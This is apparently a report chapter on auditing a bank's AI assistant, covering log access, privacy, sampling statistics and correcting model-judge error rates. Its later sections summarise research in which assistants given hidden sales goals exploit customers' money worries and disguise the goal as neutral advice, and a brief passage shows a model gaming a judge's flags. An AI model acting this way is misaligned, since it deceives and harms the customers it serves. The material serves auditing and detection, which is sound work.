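The developer's copy is valuable because the bank can't edit it. Dai and colleagues retrieved one developer's stored copies of 708 model calls and found that every one matched their own ledger. But companies that handle sensitive data often want the developer to delete its copies quickly, and some contracts require it to keep none. This protects customers but removes the best independent record. The auditor is then left with the invoices, which show volumes but no content, and whatever the bank kept.

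The bank's own retention period can be just as limiting. If the bank deletes conversations after 30 days and the auditor comes once a year, about eleven months of evidence will be gone. Legal logging duties don't fully solve this. Zhao notes that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

As a partial remedy, *aiAuthZ* makes the content of old entries unreadable but keeps the hashes and the outcome of each decision, so the chain can still be verified. An auditor could then confirm that nobody had removed entries, and perhaps check the order of events for R3, but could not check R2 or R4, which depend on what people wrote. A better remedy is to agree on a retention period that covers the audit, and to have the auditor collect the nightly hashes and entry counts from the start of the year. These contain no customer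 conversations, so the bank has little reason to refuse.

### Reading private conversations

Customers who mention hardship may also mention illness, divorce or debts to relatives. Data-protection law in Europe and elsewhere restricts who may see this information and for what purpose, so a bank can't simply email an auditor a month of chats. The bank has three main ways to limit the exposure, and each makes the audit harder.

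De-identification, which removes names, account numbers and similar details, works reasonably well for R1 and R2. For R3, the bank should replace each account number with a consistent code instead of a blank, or the auditor can't tell whether the assistant opened the right account. De-identification works least well for R4. A customer's description of losing a job at the only factory in a small town may identify the customer, but removing it also removes the evidence that R4 applied.

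The bank can instead let the auditor read the originals on its premises and computers, and take away only notes and totals. This keeps the evidence intact, but the auditor works more slowly and depends on the bank's search tools.

The most private option is an automated summary. A program labels each conversation, for example as "hardship, transferred" or "hardship, not transferred", and the auditor sees only the counts. But the program may make the same mistakes as the assistant. If neither recognises "I'm choosing between heating and the loan" as hardship, the summary will show no violation. The auditor should therefore read a sample of the original conversations, including some that the program marked as irrelevant.

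### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

A federal court in New York had to choose between such methods in a copyright case. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers joined (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers sought ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), they proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and eventually agreed to the 20 million that OpenAI had offered.

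The two sides then disagreed about how much of the sample the publishers could read. The publishers asked for all of it. OpenAI proposed to search for conversations related to the publishers' works, hand those over, and analyse the rest with automated classifiers that would not disclose the text. The publishers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their works, which would be 200 to 1,200 in the sample. OpenAI also argued that de-identification leaves private details in place, such as a user's finances or immigration status.

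Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce all 20 million conversations in de-identified form. Wang later explained that conversations reproducing articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and the others to OpenAI's defences. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against relevance. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three protections Wang relied on: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and a court order governing how the parties could use the material.

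The sample covered consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out temporary, deleted and enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text. An auditor of the bank should likewise watch for logs that only cover the period after a fix, since they can't show how the assistant behaved before it.

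In July 2026, after the orders, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They alleged that it had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of the conversations they had selected with others, and redacted the sample until it was "unusable". The publishers put the number of automatic redactions at about 19 billion, or roughly 950 per conversation, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026). OpenAI denied hiding evidence. The publishers also complained that they had earlier had to inspect OpenAI's training data on the company's laptops in a single room in San Francisco.

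Even though a court could order disclosure, the publishers waited 20 months from their first request for logs, in May 2024, to Stein's ruling. A hired auditor usually has only a contract, which should specify the records, the retention period and the place of review before the audit starts. The auditor should also keep a list of the conversations it selects, to detect substitutions, and test the redaction software on a hundred of them. If nobody can tell from the redacted text whether a customer mentioned hardship, the bank will have to let the auditor read the originals on site.

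## Sampling the logs: how many conversations, and which

Even with a complete log, an auditor can't read 200,000 conversations a month. A program can check R3 and the sign-offs for R5 in every trace, but R2 and R4 need a reader, so the auditor has to read some conversations and draw a conclusion about the rest.

### How many clean conversations are enough

Suppose the assistant breaks a rule in a share p of conversations. A randomly chosen conversation then contains no violation with probability 1 − p, and n randomly chosen conversations all contain none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in n conversations may just have been lucky. To keep the chance of such luck at 5% or less, the auditor needs

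(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a rate of 1% the formula gives 298.1, so the auditor reads 299 conversations. For 0.1% it gives 2,995. If all 299 are clean, the auditor can report with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%. This doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. It means that a deployment with a rate of 1% or more would produce such a clean sample at most 5% of the time.

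The same formula appears in *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a manual for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. For a 1% rate, the examiners read 230 items for 90% confidence, 299 for 95% and 459 for 99%. The formula doesn't include the size of the log, so as long as the log is much larger than the sample, 299 conversations support the same conclusion about 20,000 conversations as about 20 million.

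For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. Solving for p gives the *rule of three*: after n clean items, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. The rule matches the exact calculation to the nearest percentage point when n is above 30, according to *The First Positive* (2022), an article that applies it to false positives in medical testing.

Many tests of AI models are too small to support a 0.1% bound. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used test suites. Seven had at least the 299 items required for a 1% bound, but none had enough for 0.1%, since the largest had 2,100.

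The more rules an auditor tests, the more likely it is that at least one bound is wrong by chance. With five rules at 95% confidence each, that probability could be as high as 25%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests dividing the permitted error among the tests. For the bank, this would mean allowing 1% per rule, which requires 459 conversations for each rule instead of 299.

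### When the sample contains violations

If the auditor finds violations, the upper bound is the violation rate at which a sample of that size would contain that many or fewer only 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper-Pearson method. For a sample of 299 conversations, it gives the following upper bounds.

| Violations found | Rate in the sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
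| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

An auditor who finds one violation in 299 conversations can no longer claim that the rate for the whole log is under 1%, even though the rate in the sample is well below that. To be able to make the claim even after finding one violation, the auditor should plan from the start to read 473 conversations.

An auditor who gets a disappointing result can't draw another 299 conversations and report only those. If the true rate is 1%, each sample has about a 5% chance of being clean, so fourteen samples will more likely than not include at least one clean one. The OCC forbids its examiners to change the tolerance or the confidence level once they have selected the items. Publishing every sample drawn, including the bad ones, removes most of the temptation to redraw.

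When violations are common, a two-sided interval is the useful result. Suppose the assistant fails to transfer the customer in 30 of 299 sampled hardship conversations. The best estimate of the failure rate is 10%, and the exact 95% interval runs from 6.9% to 14.0%. If the true rate were 6.9%, a sample of this size would contain 30 or more failures only 2.5% of the time. If it were 14.0%, the sample would contain 30 or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time. If the bank had promised a failure rate below 5%, this sample would be strong evidence that it broke the promise.

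### Rules that rarely apply

All of this works only if the rule applies in the conversations the auditor reads. If 1% of the bank's conversations in a month, or 2,000, mention hardship, a random sample of 299 from the whole log will contain about three of them, and one sample in twenty will contain none. If the assistant handled all three correctly, the exact upper bound on its failure rate with hardship customers is 63%. An assistant that failed one hardship customer in ten would still get through this audit without a recorded failure 74% of the time.

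Only 1% of conversations mention hardship, so R4's violation rate across all conversations could hardly exceed 1%, even if the deployment broke the rule every time. The auditor could therefore truthfully report a rate below 1% without reading any conversations.

The auditor can instead draw the 299 from the 2,000 hardship conversations. A sample with no failures then supports a failure rate below 1% among the customers R4 is meant to protect. (The exact bound is 18 failures among the 2,000, slightly lower than the formula gives, because the sample is a sizeable part of the group.) The auditor would have to read about 30,000 conversations to find 299 hardship conversations by sampling from the whole log.

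Dividing by the wrong number is an easy mistake here. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on keeping AI agents within set limits, tested how often a check would wrongly accept defective work. The check accepted none of the 209 defective cases among the 271 tested. An earlier version of the paper used all 271 cases to calculate an upper bound on the rate of wrong acceptance, and got 1.4%. An outside reviewer pointed out that only a defective case can be wrongly accepted, and using just the 209 defective cases raised the bound to 1.8%. The same mistake at the bank would give 1% instead of 63%.

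An auditor who wants to sample hardship conversations first has to find them with a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into categories. Like an automated summary, the classifier may miss the same customers the assistant misunderstood. Suppose it finds 1,600 of the 2,000 hardship conversations. These customers wrote things like "I can't afford my loan", and the assistant failed only 16 of them. The other 400 wrote things like "things are a bit tight since the factory shut", and the assistant failed 300 of them. The true failure rate is 15.8%, but an auditor who samples only the conversations the classifier found will estimate about 1%.

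Reading a small random sample of the remaining 198,400 conversations reveals little about how many hardship conversations the classifier missed. More than half the time, a sample of 299 would contain none of them. The auditor could then conclude only that the classifier had missed fewer than about 1,980 (1% of 198,400), a limit higher than the number it found. Lowering that limit to about 200 would require reading 2,995 conversations and finding no misses.

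The auditor can find hardship cases with less reading by using evidence that doesn't depend on the customer's wording. The bank's loan system records who missed a payment, and its complaints team knows who wrote in afterwards. Conversations with these customers are a much smaller group, and missed cases are probably much more common among them. The auditor should also use a classifier built on a different model from the assistant's, although two models can still miss the same cases.

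### Random, stratified and risk-based selection

The auditor can combine three ways of choosing conversations, which support different conclusions.

| Method | How the auditor chooses | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every conversation has the same chance | A violation rate for the whole log, with a bound |
| Stratified | The auditor divides the log into groups and draws at random within each | A rate for each group, and a weighted rate for the whole log |
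| Risk-based | The auditor picks suspicious conversations, such as those behind complaints | Proof that particular violations happened and clues to their cause, but no rate |

In a stratified sample, each conversation represents a certain number of others in its group. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which covers human checks of AI output, gives the standard estimate of the overall rate as Σ πⱼθⱼ, where πⱼ is group j's share of the whole and θⱼ is the rate in that group's sample.

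Suppose the bank's auditor reads 300 of the 1,600 conversations that the classifier found and sees three failures. The auditor also reads 3,000 of the other 198,400 and finds six hardship conversations, five of them failures. The raw counts give eight failures in 306 hardship conversations, or 2.6%. But each conversation read from the first group represents about 5 in that group, and each one read from the second represents about 66. The weighted estimate is 347 failures among roughly 2,000 hardship conversations, or 17%, which is close to the true 15.8%.

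That estimate depends heavily on five conversations. The exact interval based on those five alone runs from about 110 to 770 failures in the large group. After reading 3,300 conversations for one rule, the auditor still can't say whether the failure rate is nearer 6% or 39%, although either would be far higher than the 1% from the classifier's group.

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) used this design on real records to examine software that redacts names, race and similar details from documents for "race-blind charging". A person checked a random sample in which each short document had a 3.84% chance of being selected and each long one had a 0.715% chance. The analysis corrected for this difference, since each long document in the sample represented about 140 long documents and each short one about 26 short ones.

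An auditor who doesn't know the selection probabilities can't correct for them. For this reason, *RealCompanion* (2026), a test built from people's real conversations with chatbots, keeps two sets of messages apart. The first contains 1,227 messages sampled without regard to content, but only 40 of the usable ones required the chatbot to remember something. The second contains 373 more such messages, found by searching for them. *RealCompanion* uses the second set to compare models, but never to calculate how often such messages occur.

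Risk-based selection is still useful. The OCC calls it judgmental sampling and tells its examiners to use it for areas of higher risk, including those that customers complain about. In one of its examples, examiners pick 24 loans and find that the bank misclassified five. They may report that finding, but not that a fifth of all the bank's loans are misclassified. Likewise, an auditor who reads 50 complaints about the bank's assistant and finds 20 violations of R4 has proved only those 20, which may be enough for the bank to find the fault. If the auditor finds no violations in the 50, the formula for 299 can't be used to put a bound on the violation rate.

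### Repeat customers and changes of prompt

One customer may contact the bank ten times about the same missed payment. If the auditor draws individual conversations at random, this doesn't invalidate the bound for that month's log. It does matter if the auditor picks customers and reads everything each of them wrote, because an assistant that misunderstands a customer once will probably do so again. The usual correction is the *design effect*,

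1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of conversations per customer and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 customers, three conversations each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2. The 300 conversations are then worth about 150, and a clean result supports a bound of 2% instead of 1%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation. A clean sample also gives the auditor no way to estimate ρ, so it is safer to read one conversation per customer.

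The auditor also has to state what they are counting. Kaur cites a safety report on Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, which gave a bad answer to four of 328 test prompts. The exact confidence interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers had collected five answers to each prompt, and the report didn't give the number of bad answers among the 1,640, so the published figure doesn't measure how often users would get a bad answer. At the bank, the share of hardship conversations that went wrong could similarly be very different from the share of hardship customers who had at least one such conversation.

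A change of prompt is a bigger problem. Suppose the bank edits the assistant's instructions on the 16th. The auditor finds no failures in 150 hardship conversations from before the edit and 15 failures in 149 from after it. The failure rate for the month is 5%, but the old version was nearly perfect and the current one fails about one time in ten. The auditor should treat each version as a separate group and draw a full sample from each. In an OCC example, a bank changed its controls six months ago, so the examiners sample only loans made since then and limit their conclusion to those loans.

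Rates of misbehaviour can also change without a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's models. For the typical category, the rate varied more during the life of one release than between one release and the next. The researchers could not separate the causes, since OpenAI had also updated the system prompt during that time. An auditor who samples one convenient week could therefore get a misleading result even if the bank says nothing has changed.

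### Why the auditor must draw the sample

The formulas assume that the auditor reads a random sample of conversations. If 40 of the 2,000 hardship conversations went wrong, a random 299 will almost always include at least one. A bank employee who chooses the 299 can leave out all 40. Even an honest employee might leave out most of the failures by sending only conversations with a completed transfer because those are easiest to retrieve.

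The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets sampling rules for audits of very large online platforms and search engines. These rules would also suit audits of banks' chatbots. The auditor must choose the size and method of the sample "without interference by the audited provider" and justify both in the report. The sample must also reflect changes to the service during the audited period and, where appropriate, concerns about vulnerable groups.

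The bank first gives the auditor a list of every conversation number in the period, and the auditor checks it against the independent counts described earlier. The auditor then picks numbers with a random number generator and records how, so that someone else can repeat the draw. The bank should learn which conversations the auditor wants only after the list is final. For R4, the auditor should also run the classifier, or at least control its settings. Otherwise the bank can shape the sample by deciding what counts as hardship.

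Sometimes the bank won't be able to produce a conversation that the auditor selected. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of companies listed in the United States, an auditor who can't examine a selected item when testing a company's controls should ordinarily count it as a failure. Ten missing conversations in an otherwise clean sample of 299 would then raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to 5.6%, so the bank has a good reason to keep its records.

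### What financial auditing can and can't lend

Financial auditors have sampled records for decades, so their standards are an obvious model. The PCAOB describes a tolerable failure rate of 5%, or possibly less, for a control that the auditor wants to rely on heavily, and 10% or more where there is other evidence. It considers a sample of 60 items with no failures enough to support the 5% rate, close to the 59 that the formula above gives. If two or more of the 60 items fail, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is unacceptably high.

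These percentages make sense for invoices partly because a failed control often does no damage. The PCAOB points out that a payment without evidence of approval may still be proper. Similarly, a loan refusal that nobody reviewed, which violates R5, may have been the right decision. But a violation of R3 can itself harm the customer, as when the assistant reads a customer's balance to an abusive former partner.

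Auditors can also express invoice errors in dollars. In an example from the standard, an auditor finds $3,000 of overstatements in a sample of 50 items out of 1,000, estimates $60,000 overall, and compares that with the amount that would matter to the accounts. Failures to connect customers in financial trouble with a person have no comparable total. At a 5% error rate, the bank would fail 100 of its 2,000 hardship customers every month, which many people would find intolerable even though the share is small. The OCC asks for lower tolerances where customers could suffer, and adds that examiners can't rule out violations without testing every item. For R3, the auditor can do that with a program.

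The other difference is that software can change all at once. A sample of October's invoices is reasonable evidence about November's if the same clerks follow the same procedure, but one line edited in the assistant's prompt on 1 November can affect every later conversation. An annual audit, like the one companies commission for their accounts, could be out of date within a day, so the bank needs at least a smaller sample after each change.

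### Violations too rare to sample

Some violations are too rare for people to find by reading conversations. Across nine categories of forbidden content, Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 violation rates from 3.7 per 100,000 replies for self-harm to 110 for sexual content. At the self-harm rate, an auditor would need to read about 81,000 random replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. The researchers used a model as the judge, which makes such volumes possible. But a judge that wrongly flagged one reply in a thousand would raise about 27 false alarms for every real self-harm case.

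Ruling out violations that nobody has thought of takes even more data. With about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.0004%, but Williams and colleagues claimed only that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred at a rate of 0.003% or more. Their bound is higher because they assumed that their search would notice a new kind only after ten appearances, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. They acknowledge that a million conversations would probably not reveal a failure that happens once in ten million, and suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting for the uneven sampling.

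*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for models that almost never fail a test. These models' failures cluster in certain kinds of test question, so the method draws more questions of those kinds and gives each a smaller weight in the estimate. The estimate is sound only if every question that could cause a failure has some chance of being selected, so the method also draws some questions from the ordinary mix, much as the bank's auditor has to keep reading some conversations that the classifier did not flag. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) adds stratification to protect against a program that predicts poorly where the failures are.

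An auditor can also learn where to look during the audit. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tested this on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from medical notes. Overall agreement with human readers was 88%, but it ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive method found the weak categories and concentrated on them. Its statistics account for checking the results repeatedly, which avoids the problem of drawing samples until one is clean.

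In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how often each test request would produce a bad response if sent repeatedly. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows, so they can forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many requests as they tested. With 299 hardship messages, the bank could in principle forecast risks for up to 299,000, or about twelve years of messages. A forecast that long would be useless because the bank will have changed its prompt many times by then, but one for the next month might reveal a risk that the 299 messages alone had not.

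## Deciding whether a conversation broke a rule

Once the auditor has drawn a sample, human reviewers, programs or language models can decide whether each conversation broke the rule.

| Method | Cost | Consistency | Usual mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | High: at three minutes each, 200,000 conversations take 10,000 hours | Good on plain facts, weaker on matters of judgement | Reading the rule differently, losing concentration |
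| Programs | Almost nothing per conversation | The same answer every time | Missing whatever nobody wrote a test for |
| Model judges | Low | Can change between runs or after an update | Misreading the rule, raising false alarms |

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts violating its content rules. Using a language model instead of people cut the cost per label by about 95%, and Pinterest now measures daily instead of monthly or quarterly. Using a program costs even less for rules that a program can check, such as R3.

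### Measuring a judge's errors

*Sensitivity* is the share of real violations that a judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean conversations that it passes. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity misses one violation in ten and wrongly flags three clean conversations in a hundred.

To measure either, the auditor needs conversations with known answers, which usually come from human reviewers. The auditor should therefore check first that the reviewers agree with each other. Raw agreement is a poor guide when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 conversations and each flags ten, but they have no flags in common. They agree on 980 conversations, or 98%, without agreeing on a single violation. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

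κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each flagged the same number at random. Here that is 98.02%, so kappa is about −0.01, no better than chance.

Reviewers agree much more on some rules than on others. Mishra and colleagues had two people label 208 cases from their flight-booking test, on questions such as whether the assistant got explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.985, though both had co-written the paper. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked two reviewers whether an assistant had used a customer's personal situation to sell something, and kappa was 0.69. R2 is probably more like the second question.

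Model judges with similar agreement scores can make very different mistakes. Liu and colleagues gave several judges the same 200 human-labelled replies, with a handling contract for each. The last column below applies the judges' error rates to a log in which 1% of conversations break a rule.

| Model judge | Agreement with people | Errors missed | Good replies flagged | False flags at a 1% violation rate |
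|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 0% | 44.7% | 98% of flags |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0% | 16.5% | 22.4% | 96% of flags |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.0% | 13.9% | 11.8% | 93% of flags |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 76% of flags |

Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people most often, but at the bank nearly all of its flags would be false alarms. The test replies were deliberately difficult, so ordinary conversations would probably cause fewer of them. The auditor still needs to know both how often the model flags replies that broke no rule and how often it misses ones that did, because an agreement score combines the two.

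### Correcting the violation rate

Suppose a model judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity reads all 200,000 of the bank's monthly conversations, and 1% of them break R2. It flags 1,800 of the 2,000 violations and 5,940 of the 198,000 clean conversations. That makes 7,740 flags, or 3.9% of the log, and about three quarters of them are false.

Most flagged conversations are false alarms because there are 99 clean conversations for every violation. For the same reason, Pinterest writes its labelling prompts to minimise false alarms while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum.

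An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards from the flags. If θ is the true violation rate, the judge flags a share

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the bank, the formula gives (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087 / 0.87 = 0.01, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

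When violations are rare, a small error in the specificity ruins the estimate. With the same 3.87% of conversations flagged, a specificity of 98% would imply a violation rate of 2.1%, while 96% would imply −0.2%, which is impossible. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²,

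where se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of conversations the judge read, and people have labelled m₀ clean conversations and m₁ violations to measure the judge.

Suppose people have labelled 500 clean conversations and 100 violations. Over 99% of the variance then comes from the specificity term, which won't shrink if the judge reads more of the log. The 95% interval for the violation rate runs from 0% to 2.5%, so the bank may have had anywhere from no violations to 5,000 that month. To narrow the interval to half a percentage point either way, people would have to label about 6,000 clean conversations. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest of the labelling between them.

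The auditor also has to measure the judge's error rates on the assistant now in use. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Dividing by a number this small magnifies every error. Using one set of error rates for both models made the worse model look better, with high confidence. If the bank switches to a new model, the error rates from last year's audit may no longer apply.

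### Repairing the estimate with human readings

A human-checked subsample avoids relying on old error rates. It is a stratified sample in which the judge's flags divide the log into two groups, and people read some conversations from each. Suppose they read 300 of the 7,740 flagged conversations and find 70 real violations, then read 3,000 of the 192,260 others and find three. The estimate is

7,740 × 70/300 + 192,260 × 3/3,000 ≈ 2,000 violations,

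with a 95% interval of roughly 1,600 to 2,500, or 0.8% to 1.3% of the log. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a more general estimator. It counts each of the judge's verdicts as the share of such verdicts that people found to be violations, then adds the average remaining error in the human-checked cases.

A bad judge makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people measure the violation rate in each group. Even a good judge doesn't improve the precision much. If people read 3,300 random conversations without a judge, the interval would be about 0.7% to 1.4%. The judge is more useful for finding violations to study. The 300 flagged conversations contained 70 violations, whereas 300 random ones would contain about three.

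### Model judges and companies' own rules

In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on 318 simulated customer-service conversations in healthcare, insurance and air travel, with guidelines based on those of real companies. They planted violations by altering some of the rules the assistant followed, favouring alterations that another model judge had missed. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 91% to 95% of the violating replies, depending on the industry, and GPT-5 flagged 78% to 84%. Judging whole conversations was much harder, and Gemini 3 Pro gave the right verdict and named the right guideline for every reply in only 49% to 57% of them.

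Most of GPT-5's mistakes came from matching a reply to the wrong guideline. It was also too strict with some compliant replies, for instance rejecting a paraphrase that the guideline allowed, and too lenient with violations. In the airline conversations, it sometimes missed a violation when the assistant kept talking instead of transferring the customer to a person. The same mistake at the bank would hide violations of R4. Yang and colleagues also trained a small model on 1,400 airline examples. It caught 87% to 89% of violations, including those in the two industries it was not trained on, so an auditor with enough labelled conversations may not need a large model.

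A judge that detects violations helps an audit only if the audit uses its findings. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined a food-and-drink ordering assistant. The automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model judge wrote notes about suspected faults in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned the order confirmation or the basket. The judge had only three categories to choose from, so it put 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". Neither the notes nor the categories affected the outcome, because the software that passed or failed conversations never read the judge's scores.

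The correction formula doesn't work on a result like that, because a check that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, which makes the formula 0/0. Before using the bank's own quality scores, an auditor should plant a few known violations and see whether they appear in the final count.

A model judge can also flag violations that did not happen. Mishra and colleagues' judge agreed with the two reviewers on only 39.6% of the 208 cases (kappa 0.084), and all its flags for missing confirmation were wrong. When the researchers trained a model to search for violations, using the judge's flags as the reward, flags for missing confirmation rose from 133 to 302, and a program confirmed none of them. The researchers then rescored everything with programs, which may miss violations that depend on meaning.

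### Assistants with hidden sales goals

Some replies are hard to judge because they are polite and sound helpful but exploit what the customer has said. Jiang and colleagues studied this by giving assistants a sales goal that customers could not see. In one example, a customer who is very short of money asks an airline's assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without the sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the system prompt told it to promote the voucher, it recommended that instead, "considering how tight things are right now".

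The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each and recorded which option each of 15 models preferred. They kept the cases with a clear preference and made the other option the deployer's goal, so that they could attribute a shift towards it to the instruction. The customer messages came in four pairs, covering distress, money, lack of knowledge and having nobody to ask. The messages in each pair differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". The instructions came in five versions, from no goal to a goal that the assistant had to hide. The test produced two replies to each combination, 619,600 in total. Two models labelled them all, and human reviewers checked 300.

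Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the deployer's goal. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in at most 2.1% of replies under every instruction. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that pushed the goal rose from 14% when no goal was given to 54% when one was openly stated. Twelve models also used customers' distress or money worries as a reason to accept the deployer's option. In the open models, the goal increased such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more when customers said they were short of money than when they said they were not.

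Jiang and colleagues then tested whether a judge who sees only the conversation can distinguish exploitation from ordinary salesmanship. Half of the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Small models fine-tuned on labelled examples were 79% accurate when given only the reply and 83% accurate when also given the customer's message. General-purpose models judging *zero-shot*, without any training examples, averaged at most 62%, and the best of them was tested only on replies from assistants that had not been instructed to hide the goal.

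Even the fine-tuned detectors would give an auditor many false alarms. When 9% of replies were exploitative, about a third of the detectors' flags were wrong, and they missed about a third of the exploitative replies. The misses were concentrated among vulnerable customers, possibly because sympathetic and exploitative replies both mention the customer's troubles.

### Whether the deployer or the model caused it

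If the bank's assistant tells a worried customer to move their savings into the bank's fund, it breaks R2 whether or not the bank told it to sell. Models sometimes push an option without any instruction, so a pushy reply doesn't prove that the deployer asked for one. But an instruction to sell would suggest that the bank broke its policy deliberately, and the bank could fix the problem by deleting that instruction.

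Jiang and colleagues tested whether a conversation reveals if an assistant's push came from a hidden goal or arose spontaneously. They measured AUROC, which is how often a detector rates a push from a hidden goal as more suspicious than a spontaneous one. Guessing gives 50%. Detectors trained on openly stated goals scored about 94% on goals of the same kind. When the system prompt told the assistant to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser, the score fell to 61% for the open models and 53% for the closed ones. Two human reviewers correctly judged 56% and 66% of such replies. The exploitation was still detectable, at about 90%, so an outsider may be able to show that a reply exploited a customer but not that the deployer wanted it to.

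Training detectors on a more varied mix of instructions, including ones to hide the goal, raised their score on hidden goals in the closed models from 53% to 84%. When the mix contained no form of hiding, detectors scored only 60% on hidden goals in the open models. Training on openly stated goals and two disguises (a caring friend and a neutral list of facts) raised the score on an unseen third disguise, the neutral adviser, to 82%. Even a score of 84% is far too low to accuse a particular bank based on one conversation.

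An auditor with inside access can read the system prompt and send the same customer message many times, with and without the suspicious sentence in the prompt. If the push mostly disappears without that sentence, the sentence caused it. For outsiders, Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms hosting these assistants make deployers register their commercial goals. An outside auditor could then attribute the push by looking up those goals, provided that deployers registered them honestly.

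### Settling disputed cases

Reviewers will disagree about some conversations, and the bank will disagree with some of the reviewers' decisions. At Pinterest, policy experts examine doubtful flags that strongly affect an estimate and decide whether each reveals an unclear policy, a new kind of harm or a mistake by the model. In one review of the ordering assistant, Zhang and colleagues put each suspected defect through a second check meant to refute it. Of the 147, 85 survived and 22 were mistakes by the reviewer or the judge.

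The bank should be able to contest a verdict too, since it may have evidence the auditor missed. For example, its phone records might show that a customer the assistant seemed to abandon was already talking to a loan officer. But the bank shouldn't make the final decision. Pinterest's experts apply their own company's rules, which is reasonable for internal measurement but would defeat the purpose of an outside audit. In a fairer arrangement, two reviewers would judge each conversation separately, and a third person, named before the audit starts, would settle their disagreements and the bank's appeals.

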